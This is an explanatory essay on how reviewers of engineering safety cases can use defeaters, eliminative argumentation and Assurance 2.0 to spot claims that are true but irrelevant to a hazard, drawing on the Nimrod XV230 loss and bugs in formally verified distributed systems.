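# Using defeaters to find safety claims that are true but irrelevant

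## How a safety claim can be true and still not matter

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An assurance case makes the same kind of argument for other critical properties, such as security. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. It has since spread to railways, cars, aircraft, medical devices and defence.

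The company that builds or runs the system usually writes the safety case, or pays consultants to write it. A regulator or an independent assessor then reviews it. In the UK, Norway, Australia and New Zealand, operators of nuclear plants, public transport and defence equipment must have a safety case, according to a notice from AmSECT, an American society for specialists in heart-lung machines. Since October 2023, the UK has applied the rule to high-rise residential buildings too. The reviewer starts at a disadvantage because developers know more about their products than regulators do. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, counts this gap in knowledge among the reasons for having safety cases.

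Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, says that any such case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The argument is a hierarchy in which a top claim about the whole system rests on subclaims, which may rest on further subclaims, down to evidence such as test results, analyses and proofs. Hawkins gives the example of a pump that delivers controlled doses of insulin to patients. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. It rests on three subclaims, one for each hazard (a condition of the system that could lead to harm): blood sugar that falls too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection. The step from the subclaims to the top claim is an inference, which authors often leave unwritten. Here the inference is roughly that the pump is safe if its makers have dealt with these three hazards, which holds only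 if there is no fourth hazard.

Steps like this support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) write the general form as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are exceptions. The formula ends in dots because nobody can complete the list of exceptions. Each exception is a defeater, a stated reason to doubt some part of the safety case.

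### One clean result, three kinds of doubt

John Goodenough, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in his slides *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015). The claim is that a system is acceptably reliable, which he defines as a probability of failure on demand below 0.001, with 99% statistical certainty. The evidence is that static analysis, in which a software tool examines a program's code without running it, found no coding errors. The inference connecting them is that a system without statically detectable coding errors is acceptably reliable.

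A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim itself may be false. In the example, the defeater is that the code may contain errors of the kind the tool looks for, and the clean result is meant to remove this doubt.

An undermining defeater is a reason the evidence may be invalid. Goodenough lists four: the analysis tool may miss errors it should catch, the staff may have used it wrongly, someone reviewing the possible errors may have overlooked a real one, or part of the code may not have been analyzed.

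An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is valid. For example, a system can fail because of timing errors, design errors such as a user interface that makes mistakes likely, or errors in the specification or requirements. Static analysis of the code detects none of these, so the system may be unsafe even if the analysis correctly finds no errors.

Suppose the engineers resolve all four undermining doubts. The tool is excellent, they ran it correctly on every line, and a careful reviewer checked the output. The code then has no statically detectable errors, but if it runs an insulin pump, a nurse may still misread the dose on the screen. Goodenough distinguishes the trustworthiness of evidence, which is whether it is valid, from its relevance, which is how far the conclusion follows from it. He rates the absence of statically detectable errors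 as weak evidence of reliability. It is some evidence, because it rules out one class of fault, but the claim is about a failure rate, and the result doesn't show how often other classes of fault occur.

A relevance defeater is a type of undercutting defeater that raises the objection that a claim is true but does not settle whether the hazard is under control. Eliminative argumentation, Assurance 2.0 and confidence arguments each give a reviewer a place to record this objection and a procedure for dealing with it.

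### Why verification misses it

Verification checks whether a claim is true. An assessor who verifies the static analysis will run the tool again, check its version and settings, and compare the list of analysed files with the list of shipped files. These checks address only the undermining defeaters. They give the assessor more reason to believe the claim, but no more reason to believe that it bears on the hazard. They could also make things worse, because a claim that has survived hard checking looks like a strong part of the case even if it is irrelevant.

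Goodenough and colleagues show the same thing in testing with a toy program made of four blocks of code. The engineers want to know whether any block contains an error so gross that every run through it fails. They run one test, which passes through blocks 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds. This removes the doubt about those three blocks but not about block 3. If they ran the same test a thousand more times, they would have a thousand more true statements, each with a log file to prove it, but would learn nothing new about block 3. Goodenough and colleagues conclude that a test that eliminates no defeater is irrelevant and cannot raise confidence in any claim.

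The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) applies all three kinds of doubt to cases that contain a formal proof. Even a flawless proof about a model of the system doesn't show that the system behaves like the model.

Civil aviation provides a real example. The guidelines for airliner software, known as DO-178C, set 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Rushby points out that the top claim in this kind of software case is correctness, meaning that the code meets the system requirements. Safety is the top claim of a separate case for the whole system. He reported that, as of 2015, investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements that the software then carried out. Rushby presents this record as a success, and it mostly is. But in those incidents, the claim that the software was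 correct could have been true and thoroughly verified without helping the people on board.

### The pull of checkable claims

A checkable claim is one that an available test, measurement or proof can settle. Safety cases tend to fill up with these claims, even when no one is being dishonest.

Safety cases can contain true but irrelevant claims partly because evidence is easier to complete than the argument connecting it to safety. Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, observes that the raw evidence, meaning the results of tests and verification procedures, is the part of a case that authors most often lay out clearly and rigorously. He calls this in principle the easy part, since it needs only commitment and enough effort. The arguments are harder because they must establish how much confidence a year of successful test operation or a good development process should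 add, and how much uncertainty about the future environment should take away. Often no sound scientific knowledge links these things to the property in question, so an author with a deadline can finish the test report but not the research needed to establish the link.

The cost of evidence can have the same effect. Strigini writes that an organisation that has spent heavily on collecting evidence will naturally want that evidence to contribute to the claims, which can push the people building the argument to go beyond what is feasible. Similarly, a firm that already owns a static analyser will have static analysis results to put in its case, whatever the main hazard is.

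An assessor who knows the system less well than its makers can confirm that a test passed, but may not know enough to confirm that it was the right test. An author who wants the safety case approved therefore has an incentive to offer claims the assessor can check, and the assessor has an incentive to welcome them.

These problems are not a reason to avoid checkable claims. Strigini is at least as worried about the usual alternative, expert judgement, because the hardest steps of a case often rest on experts' opinions without any record showing that those experts judge such matters well. He sees no easy solution for the most demanding systems, since feasible amounts of testing give too little confidence and proofs leave some aspects of the system uncovered. The problem with checkable claims arises when a case shifts from saying that something can be checked to treating it as what matters,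 without acknowledging the change.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for the wider phenomenon in which safety activities provide unwarranted assurance. They find it in daily safety work as well as in accidents studied with hindsight.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Hawkins defines confirmation bias in safety cases as the habit of seeking evidence for a conclusion chosen in advance while tending to ignore information that may contradict it. Writing a safety case encourages this bias because the writers begin by stating that the system is safe.

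The best-known example is the safety case for RAF Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, after the aircraft had refuelled in the air, leaked fuel on a hot pipe caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the executive summary of the official inquiry, names the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team as responsible for the safety case, with the technology company QinetiQ as adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage that the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes.

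Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork because they thought they already knew the answer.

It was true that the aircraft had flown for 30 years, but Haddon-Cave's later account, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), shows how little this established about its safety. Since the 1960s the design had allowed fuel to come into contact with pipes at 400 degrees, and fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed nobody. The long record therefore included both leaks and hot pipes, but not yet a leak that reached a hot pipe where it could start a fire. The record also came from younger aircraft, many of them flown less hard than the fleet was from the late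 1990s onwards.

The safety case left 40% of the risks without proper closure or mitigation, including the fatal one. The summary that Parallel Project Training reproduces lists the relevant fire hazard, H73, as "Open" and "Unclassified". The safety case also did not address the lack of any fire suppression system in the bay where the fire began.

The Nimrod safety case is an imperfect example of true but irrelevant claims, because it contained many errors and anyone who read the entry for H73 could see that the work was unfinished. But it does show how assuming that an aircraft is safe governs what people pay attention to. Haddon-Cave wrote of incompetence, complacency and cynicism among the people involved. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of his review, he also described a ministry under orders to cut its logistics costs by 20% in five years, and held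 that such pressures partly explained, but did not excuse, the failures of the officers in charge.

An outside reviewer is a partial remedy at best. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that reviewers suffer from the same confirmation bias as the people who write the case. This is her first objection to regulating by safety case in her mailing-list post *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of the bias. Audits don't necessarily help either. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

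### Looking for doubts instead

Haddon-Cave complained that people preparing military safety cases generally argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined why hazards might make it unsafe. Goodenough and colleagues credit Francis Bacon with the principle that confidence in a hypothesis grows as people identify reasons for doubting it and eliminate them. They call this eliminative induction. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed it further in the twentieth century. On this view, favourable results increase confidence only to the extent that they remove doubts.

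The theory of defeaters comes from another philosopher, John Pollock, who worked on defeasible reasoning, in which new information can require you to give up a well-supported conclusion. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, dates his classification to work of 1970 and 1974. His example of an undercutting defeater is a red light shining on an object that looks red. Normally, looking red is a reason to think the object is red. Learning about the light removes that reason but doesn't show that the object is some other colour, since red things also look red in red light. Pollock accepted only rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues took the undermining kind from later work by Henry Prakken.

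The red light matters in practice because a reviewer who raises an undercutting defeater only has to show that the claim would look just as good if the system were dangerous. The reviewer doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous or that anyone made a mistake in the tests. Developers often hear such a doubt as an accusation and respond with more proof that the claim is true, which doesn't resolve the doubt.

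The reviewer should assume that each claim in a safety case is true and ask how the harm could still happen. For example, even if the pump's code has no statically detectable errors, a patient could still get too much insulin because the screen is easy to misread, a requirement set the maximum dose too high, or a timing fault delivered the same dose twice. Finding three answers in three minutes suggests that the claim does little to control that hazard. If the reviewer can't find any, the claim may be a good one, or the reviewer may not know enough about the system and should ask the people who run and maintain it. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, none of those people helped draw up the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

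## Laying out the argument with eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation is a way of laying out a safety case based on Bacon's principle that confidence grows as people remove doubts. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein set out the procedure in the four-page *Eliminative Induction* (2013) and gave the method its present name in a longer report in 2015. BlackBerry QNX, an operating-system maker that used the method for a safety certification in 2018, regards the concept as much the same under both names. The method produces a diagram of claims, evidence and doubts, which tools for Assurance 2.0 can also hold. A reviewer can also draw one for someone else's safety case, written in an ordinary format, to see which doubts its evidence removes.

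### The procedure, on a keypad

Goodenough and colleagues use the example of a keypad on a medical device, where staff type treatment settings. They start with the claim that the makers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad's design.

Next, Goodenough and colleagues list three rebutting defeaters by asking which design errors would make the claim false: a finger may push two keys at once, different users may read the same marking differently, and one push may register twice, which engineers call key bounce. Each is specific enough for someone to recognise it when it happens. They find it useful to list the defeaters before thinking about how to eliminate them. This order helps avoid irrelevant claims, because an author who starts from the evidence already available will tend to think of the doubts it removes.

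They then look for evidence against each doubt in turn. To remove the doubt about markings, the makers must show that the markings are unambiguous. That claim would be false if experts reviewing the design found an ambiguity, or if trial logs showed that an ambiguity had caused user errors. The makers have a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors.

An ordinary safety case can stop here, and Goodenough and colleagues draw one that does. Eliminative argumentation adds the inference rule, written out in words. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, on whom Goodenough and colleagues drew in their 2012 report, called this rule the warrant. With the rule on paper, a reviewer can attack the evidence and the rule separately. Put into plain words, the argument about the markings looks like this:

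- **Claim:** the keypad markings are unambiguous.
  - *Unless* analysis of the design reveals ambiguities.
    - **Evidence:** a design review found none.
      - *But* the reviewers looked at an old version of the design. (eliminated)
    - **Rule:** if a review finds no ambiguities, the markings are unambiguous.
      - *Unless* the review process was deficient. (eliminated, because the review followed accepted practice)
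  - *Unless* users made errors because they misread the markings.
    - **Evidence:** the logs show no user errors.
      - *But* the logs are inaccurate. (eliminated)
    - **Rule:** if users made no errors, the markings are unambiguous.
      - *Unless* there were too few trials to expose an ambiguity. (eliminated)
      - *Unless* the users were atypical. (open)
      - *Unless* the conditions of use were atypical. (open)

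In the original diagram, claims and rules are rectangles, and defeaters are octagons labelled R (rebutting), UM (undermining) or UC (undercutting). "But" always introduces an undermining defeater and "Unless" introduces either of the other kinds, so readers can tell from the first word whether a doubt concerns the evidence.

The two open doubts are relevance defeaters. Suppose the trial users were young engineers in a bright laboratory. The logs would accurately record many trials without errors, but they would be weak evidence about whether a tired nurse on a dim ward would make errors. In the ordinary version of the case, the same logs appear directly under the claim, and the branch looks finished.

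### When a branch may stop

Doubts can be raised indefinitely, so the method needs a stopping rule. Goodenough and colleagues stop when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible, and mark it with a shaded circle. This leaves a lot to judgement, and their own example stops at a questionable point. They answer the doubt that a review was deficient with the claim that it followed accepted practices for reviewing how people use a design, and stop there. That claim is easy to check, but a team can follow accepted practices and still miss an ambiguity, such as one that appears only when glare falls on the keys. A strict reviewer would write out the missing rule, "if the review followed accepted practice, it was not deficient", and reopen the branch.

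A rule that is true by definition is a firmer place to stop. In the toy program of Goodenough and colleagues, one such rule is that if each block has run successfully at least once, no block contains a gross error. This rule has no exceptions, because a gross error would have made the run fail. But the next rule up, which goes from "no block contains a gross error" to "the program contains no gross error", fails if someone left a block off the list. A reviewer who checks only the rule nearest the evidence will miss this.

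Being able to gather more evidence is not always a reason to keep a branch open either. In another of their examples, the doubt is that more than one failure occurred in 15,000 tests. They hold that once 15,000 successful tests have removed this doubt, running 30,000 would add no confidence. The larger number of successful tests would support a lower failure rate, but that is a different claim and should appear separately on the diagram.

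Some of the rules are looser in practice. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) speak of resolving doubts, since engineers often can't eliminate them completely. They mark evidence "OK" if they accept it without further doubt and "UNA" if it is not yet available, and they mark a doubt "Res" if they accept that it remains. Their introductory example is a forecast of snow in Vancouver. One doubt is that the temperature may not drop far enough, which they resolve with evidence marked "OK". Another is that there may be too little moisture, which they answer with a storm over the Pacific. But the storm may miss the city or the wind may change, and the evidence against both possibilities is open to doubts that they mark "Res".

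In the original method, a claim could not rest on subclaims. Diemert and colleagues allow this because a complex claim is easier to argue in pieces. But it makes the reviewer's job harder, because each split adds an inference. Unless someone writes a rule for that inference, the argument leaves a step unstated, as an ordinary safety case does.

### Where irrelevance becomes visible

A relevance defeater usually appears as an undercutting defeater on a written rule. For example, Goodenough challenges the rule that clean static analysis means acceptable reliability with the defeater "unless there are other kinds of errors that are encountered too often". The words "too often" are useful because they show that the developer needs some estimate of how often those other errors cause failures, rather than another scan of the code.

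For this to work, the rule has to go all the way from the evidence to the claim. A softer rule, such as "clean analysis results support reliability", is no use to a reviewer because nobody can object to it, though authors will be tempted to write one. Goodenough's version is plainly too strong, and the reviewer finds the gap by noticing this.

Irrelevance can also show up as a rebutting defeater that no available check can eliminate. Suppose the keypad's makers own a rig that measures key bounce and can hire experts to review the markings, but have no way to watch staff use the device on a ward. They can answer two of their three doubts thoroughly, but have nothing to answer the third, about pushing two keys at once. If double presses are the main way the device harms patients, then what the makers have established about bounce and markings is true but does little to show that the device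 is safe.

An author who chose the claims to fit the available checks could leave double presses out. A diagram that starts from the doubts keeps the gap visible, but the author can still hide it by rewording the doubt until a check fits. For example, "unless users push two keys at once" could become "unless testers pushed two keys at once during the factory trial", which the trial can eliminate. So a reviewer should compare the wording of each defeater with the hazard, as well as with the evidence below it.

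### A mathematical proof as evidence

Engineers generally trust a proof more than other kinds of evidence about software. In an example from Diemert and colleagues, code inspection and unit tests together justify moderate confidence that a sorting routine has no defect. A formal proof would raise this to high confidence, because testing and inspection can't establish that defects are absent. A proof is also the purest example of a checkable claim, since a computer can verify every step.

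Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, drew a general schema for arguments that use a proof. The claim is that a system S has a property P. A note defines "has" by stating how much P may vary and how much confidence is required that the system stays within that limit. The rebutting defeater is that a counterexample exists, meaning some case in which S lacks P. The evidence against this is a proof that a statement Q holds in a model M of the system, where Q is P translated into the terms of the model. Their inference rule, which they label "inference to reality", is that if Q holds in the model, no counterexample exists in the system.

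Three doubts attach to this:

- *But* the proof has a bug. This is an undermining defeater.
- *Unless* the model is not credible. Its structure or assumed environment may not match the system, its parameters may be wrong, or it may be so badly built that people can't prove even trivial properties of it.
- *Unless* P and Q are not equivalent, so that the theorem is about something other than the property wanted.

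Checking the proof by computer deals with the bug and leaves both of the undercutting defeaters where they were.

In Goodenough and Weinstock's first example, someone has a physical triangle with a right angle between sides of length 3 and 4, and claims that the third side, C, is 5. In the model, Pythagoras' theorem gives √(3² + 4²) = 5 exactly. For the real triangle, they define the claim as C being within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence.

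The real triangle has measurement errors. Each of the two known sides is accurate to within 0.02, and the angle θ to within 1 degree, all with 99% confidence. For an angle that may not be exactly right, the formula is C = √(A² + B² − 2AB cos θ), where A and B are the two known sides. Running the errors through it, Goodenough and Weinstock found that C is within 0.05 of 5 with 99% confidence, but within 0.02 of 5 with only 66% confidence. So the claim fails, even though nobody has found anything wrong with Pythagoras. (Treating the three errors as independent and normally distributed gives about 73%, which doesn't change the verdict.)

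The calculation also shows that the angle measurement most needs improving. An error of 0.02 in the shorter side changes C by about 0.012, and the same error in the longer side changes it by 0.016, but an error of 1 degree in the angle changes it by 0.042. If the angle were exactly 90 degrees, independent errors in the two sides would leave C within 0.02 of 5 with 99% confidence, which is exactly what the claim requires. The triangle's owner should therefore spend money on measuring the angle, not on a more rigorous proof.

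Goodenough and Weinstock say they were fortunate to have a formula for how much an inaccurate model reduces confidence in the conclusion. For most systems, nobody can calculate this, so the reviewer has to judge the model's credibility from indirect signs.

### The engine that only authorised users can start

Their more realistic example is an engine with an authentication protocol, which checks who is trying to start it. The claim is that an unauthenticated user can't start the engine, with a probability of failure on demand below 0.001 and 99% confidence. The rebutting defeater is that the protocol has a defect that would let such a user start it. The evidence is a proof about a state machine, a model of the protocol's possible states and the moves between them. It shows that an unauthenticated user can never reach the state called "start engine".

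The doubts follow the schema. The proof may have a bug, the model may not be credible, or the theorem may not correctly express what people mean by authentication. Goodenough and Weinstock spend most effort on the model and offer four claims in its favour:

- It is a revision of earlier models for which the property could not be proven.
- A tool derived it from the actual code.
- Every state in it is reachable.
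- Its internal consistency checks all pass.

The claim that no unauthenticated user can reach the "start engine" state could be true only because of a modelling mistake. If the mistake had cut that state off from all the others, no user of any kind could reach it. The theorem would be true and a computer would confirm it, but it would be no evidence of whether the protocol works. Checking that authorised users can reach the state takes little effort and rules this out.

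Goodenough and Weinstock also list the doubt that the model's conditions and frequencies may not match how the engine actually operates. None of the four claims comes from observing an engine in operation, so a reviewer would want evidence that does.

The top rule in the engine example also has a gap. In the general schema, the top rule is that if no counterexample exists, the system has the property, which is true by definition. The engine example replaces "counterexample" with "defect in the protocol", which is narrower and easier to check. Its top rule is therefore that if the protocol has no defects, an unauthenticated user can't start the engine. This isn't true by definition, because a thief might bypass the protocol by connecting the starter wires directly. Even with a perfect proof and a perfect model, the case would not cover hot-wiring. Goodenough and Weinstock attach no defeater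 to this rule, but it needs a relevance defeater.

### Real bugs in systems with proofs

Failures in software with machine-checked proofs can show whether the doubts in the schema matter in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three distributed systems with such proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers and must give consistent answers even when messages are lost or, in many designs, when a computer crashes. The researchers read the code, tested it under deliberately difficult conditions, and found 16 bugs, which they reported to the developers.

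They sorted the bugs by location, without using the vocabulary of defeaters, but their classes match the doubts in the proof schema closely.

| Location of the bug | Number | Matching doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | The model is not credible (undercutting) |
| Specification, the statement of what the system should do | 2 | The theorem is not equivalent to the property wanted (undercutting) |
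| Verification tools | 3 | The proof has a bug (undermining) |

The shim layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment, and the proofs applied only where those assumptions held. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, but a read may return only part of the request, and when that happened the server crashed. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. One duplicated message was enough to make a client see a reply without the request that had caused it. Verdi also erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data.

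IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated this by changing seven lines of code to switch off the handling of duplicate requests. The altered server still passed verification. The original server handled duplicates correctly, so this bug harmed nobody, but the defeater was valid because a server that carried out the same request twice could also pass verification. IronFleet's developers disagreed that it was a bug. They had proved linearizability, a strong form of consistency, which they understood not to include exactly-once execution, and they added a comment to the code to clarify this. In many arguments about whether P and Q are equivalent, a reviewer can expect two groups of experts to read the same word differently.

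The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that a photo existed whenever the post announcing it did. By mistake, it checked the post again, so the check always succeeded.

One tool bug was in IronFleet's build program, which read the first message from the verifier and ignored a later one reporting that the prover, the component that does the reasoning, had crashed. The build program then reported the code as verified, even for programs that asserted a falsehood. A packaging error that combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries caused this kind of crash. The remaining tool bug made a verifier report success when a user interrupted it halfway. In both cases the proof was missing rather than faulty, but that undermines the evidence in the same way. Fonseca and colleagues found no critical bug in the parts of the verifiers that reason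 about proofs.

Thirteen of the 16 bugs therefore match undercutting defeaters. Someone who repeated the verification with perfect tools would have found none of the thirteen.

The proofs still had value. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Over one year, developers and users of four comparable systems without proofs reported 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems were larger products with many users and the verified ones were research prototypes. They also warn that three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample, and that they may have missed problems elsewhere because they focused on source code and specifications.

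Which doubt a bug falls under also depends on the top claim. Nine of the 11 shim layer bugs made servers crash or hang. The developers of Verdi and Chapar had tried to prove only that the systems' answers are consistent, not that the systems keep responding, and a stopped server gives no inconsistent answers. A crash may be tolerable if the hazard is a wrong entry in a patient's record. But if the hazard is that a doctor can't open the record in an emergency, the theorem leaves out a property the system needs, so those nine bugs also belong under "not equivalent to the property wanted".

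Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, and a reviewer can ask developers for checks of the same kind:

- For the model, the tests duplicate and reorder network messages, interrupt disk writes and produce false system errors, to see whether the software copes.
- For the specification, a program disables pieces of the code at random and checks whether verification still succeeds. If it does, the specification doesn't cover whatever that code was doing. Finding the IronFleet gap this way took an average of 18 attempts in one function and 8,015 in another.
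- For the tools, the tests make verification fail on purpose and check that the tools report the failure.

None of these involves checking the proof again. They try to find out whether the proof would notice if something were wrong.

### Nobody can show that the list of doubts is complete

The main objection to eliminative argumentation is that confidence depends on having thought of the right doubts, and nobody can show that the list is complete. An author could eliminate every doubt on the diagram and still overlook a hazard that could kill someone.

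In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues, who invented eliminative argumentation, accepted that a list of defeaters is unlikely to be complete. They compared it to a hazard analysis, which is also unlikely to identify everything, because the environment may change or people may use the system in ways nobody imagined. They wrote that the best one can hope for is to find as many defeaters as is reasonable and practicable. A year later, Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged that most people find the endless supply of doubts disturbing at first. They replied that every safety case is open to revision when new information arrives, and that developers always decide at some point that they have dealt with enough doubts. Eliminative argumentation makes that decision explicit, so that others can review it.

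Diemert and colleagues go further, conceding that listing doubts does not by itself cure confirmation bias, because it replaces the question "Do the sub-claims completely support the top-level claim?" with "Have all doubts been identified?". The people writing a safety case must then also argue that they are unlikely to have missed anything important. Diemert and colleagues give the example of a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work through a system's components and ask how each could fail. The writers might argue that the list of failures is complete because experienced people used a systematic method. Diemert and colleagues still expect some doubt to remain, and think the writers should report it to stakeholders as a risk.

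This is a convincing defence of the method when the alternative is an ordinary safety case, which has the same gap and a format that draws less attention to it. It is a much weaker defence of any particular list of doubts. Reviewers can check the claim that the team was experienced and the method systematic, and it is usually true. But it is relevant only if experienced people using a systematic method don't overlook important doubts, and few reviewers would accept that rule once they saw it written down.

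All 16 bugs in the verified systems fall under one of the three doubts in the proof schema, which Goodenough and Weinstock had drawn up two years earlier, so the list was complete at that general level. But Verdi's developers could not have learned from "unless the model is not credible" that a network read can return half a request. Fonseca and colleagues found the specific problems by reading code, disturbing the software's environment, and checking whether each bug in one system also appeared in the others. A list with all the right headings is of little use until someone has done this sort of work under each of them, and a reviewer should ask who did it and how.

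## Laying out the argument with Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing and checking safety cases, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby presented in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Its users first build a positive argument that the system is safe, using only five kinds of step, and then search for defeaters, whereas people who use eliminative argumentation start with the reasons a claim might be false. At two of these kinds of step, people writing a safety case can easily replace the claim that matters with one they can check, so reviewers know where to look first.

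### A verdict that new information would not change

Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to give indefeasible confidence, which *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) explains as meaning that "no credible new information would change the judgement". The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" fails this test, because anyone who learned that its design let fuel reach hot pipes had a good reason to change their mind.

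Indefeasible confidence does not require certainty. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) allows a finished case to contain doubts that people have examined and knowingly accepted. For example, engineers may design a system to survive two faults, recognise that three could occur, and record why they accept that risk. Confidence is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that people haven't noticed or haven't decided how to handle.

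By the same standard, developers and reviewers can stop once they are confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. As with eliminative argumentation, nobody can show that the list of doubts is complete, so a reviewer has to judge how hard and how competently people looked for them.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step to be deductive, which means that if the claims below it are true, the claim above it must be true. Goodenough and colleagues put "usually" and a list of exceptions into the general form of a step. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that if a step merely suggests its conclusion, it contains a doubt that nobody has named, and they would rather name it and deal with it. Where authors can't make a step deductive, they may leave it as it is, provided they mark it. The premises are still only reasonable or plausible, and so is the conclusion.

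### Five steps and a sideclaim

The steps are easiest to see on the insulin pump from Hawkins. The examples in the table are invented.

| Step | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a general claim with a more precise one | "The pump is adequately safe" becomes "every dose is within 5% of the dose entered" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts, such as hazards, components or periods of time | One claim each for too much insulin, too little insulin and infection |
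| Substitution | Supports a claim about one property or description of the system with a claim about another | "The code meets its specification" supports "the pump delivers the dose entered" |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | The pump's failure rate comes from the failure rates of its motor and sensor |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to a test, analysis or review | The test log supports "all 4,000 tests passed" |

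A typical case has concretion near the top. Substitution steps then connect claims about the whole system to claims about its design and code, and evidence supports the claims at the bottom. Decomposition or calculation can appear anywhere in between.

Most steps also have a sideclaim, a condition that must hold for the step to be valid. When authors split safety into hazards, the sideclaim is that they have found all the hazards and considered them both individually and in combination. For the pump, stating this sideclaim makes the possibility of a fourth hazard explicit, so someone has to justify ruling it out.

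In logical terms, the step means "if the sideclaim is true, then if the subclaims are true, the parent claim is true". This is equivalent to adding the sideclaim to the list of subclaims, and Bloomfield and Rushby treat it that way. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) argue that this loses a distinction, because if the sideclaim is false, people can't conclude anything about the parent claim from the subclaims, whether those are true or not. The distinction is useful to a reviewer because even true subclaims are irrelevant to the parent claim when the sideclaim is false.

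The strength of a sideclaim depends on its support. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that authors might support the claim that they have found all the hazards with evidence that they diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This has the same weakness as the appeal to accepted practice in the keypad example, because it replaces a claim about the pump with a claim about the process.

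### When "safe" becomes something precise

Concretion is necessary because nobody can test whether a system is "safe" until someone says what that means. It is also the earliest point where a case can go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of "the system shall be correct" becoming "the system shall satisfy its high-level requirements". If one of those requirements is wrong, the engineers can establish the precise claim beyond doubt while the system does something dangerous. This is what happened in the airliner incidents that Rushby described, where software correctly implemented faulty requirements.

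In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that the most anyone can prove is that a program satisfies a formal specification. He added that mathematical argument can't establish whether the specification does something useful.

A concretion can also happen without anyone writing it down. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an electrician who has installed a new light and wants to show that it is OK. The argument splits this into claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and the electrician can support all three by turning on the light. Then someone objects that any of the three might soon fail. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the problem to a missing concretion step, since "OK" had come to mean "OK now". They suggest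 a fuller definition, that the light works now and can be expected to keep working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use, which turning it on once does little to support.

Concretion usually comes near the top of the argument, so a mistake there affects everything below it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a doubt about such a step calls the whole development into question, because the rest of the argument may establish the wrong claim. A reviewer should therefore read the concretion steps before any of the evidence, and ask how someone could be harmed while the precise claim stayed true. With the pump in the table, every dose could be within 5% of the dose entered, and a patient could still die because a nurse misread the screen and entered ten times the intended dose.

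### From what the evidence is to what it means

The other swap happens near the bottom of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using evidence in two steps. The lower step, evidence incorporation, gives a measured claim, which states only what the evidence directly shows. A substitution step then supports a useful claim, which states what the case's authors take the evidence to mean.

The main example is test coverage. The measured claim is that engineers wrote tests from the requirements and that these tests achieved modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding measure of how much of a program's logic the tests exercise. The tests must make each decision come out both true and false, and must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that can never run.

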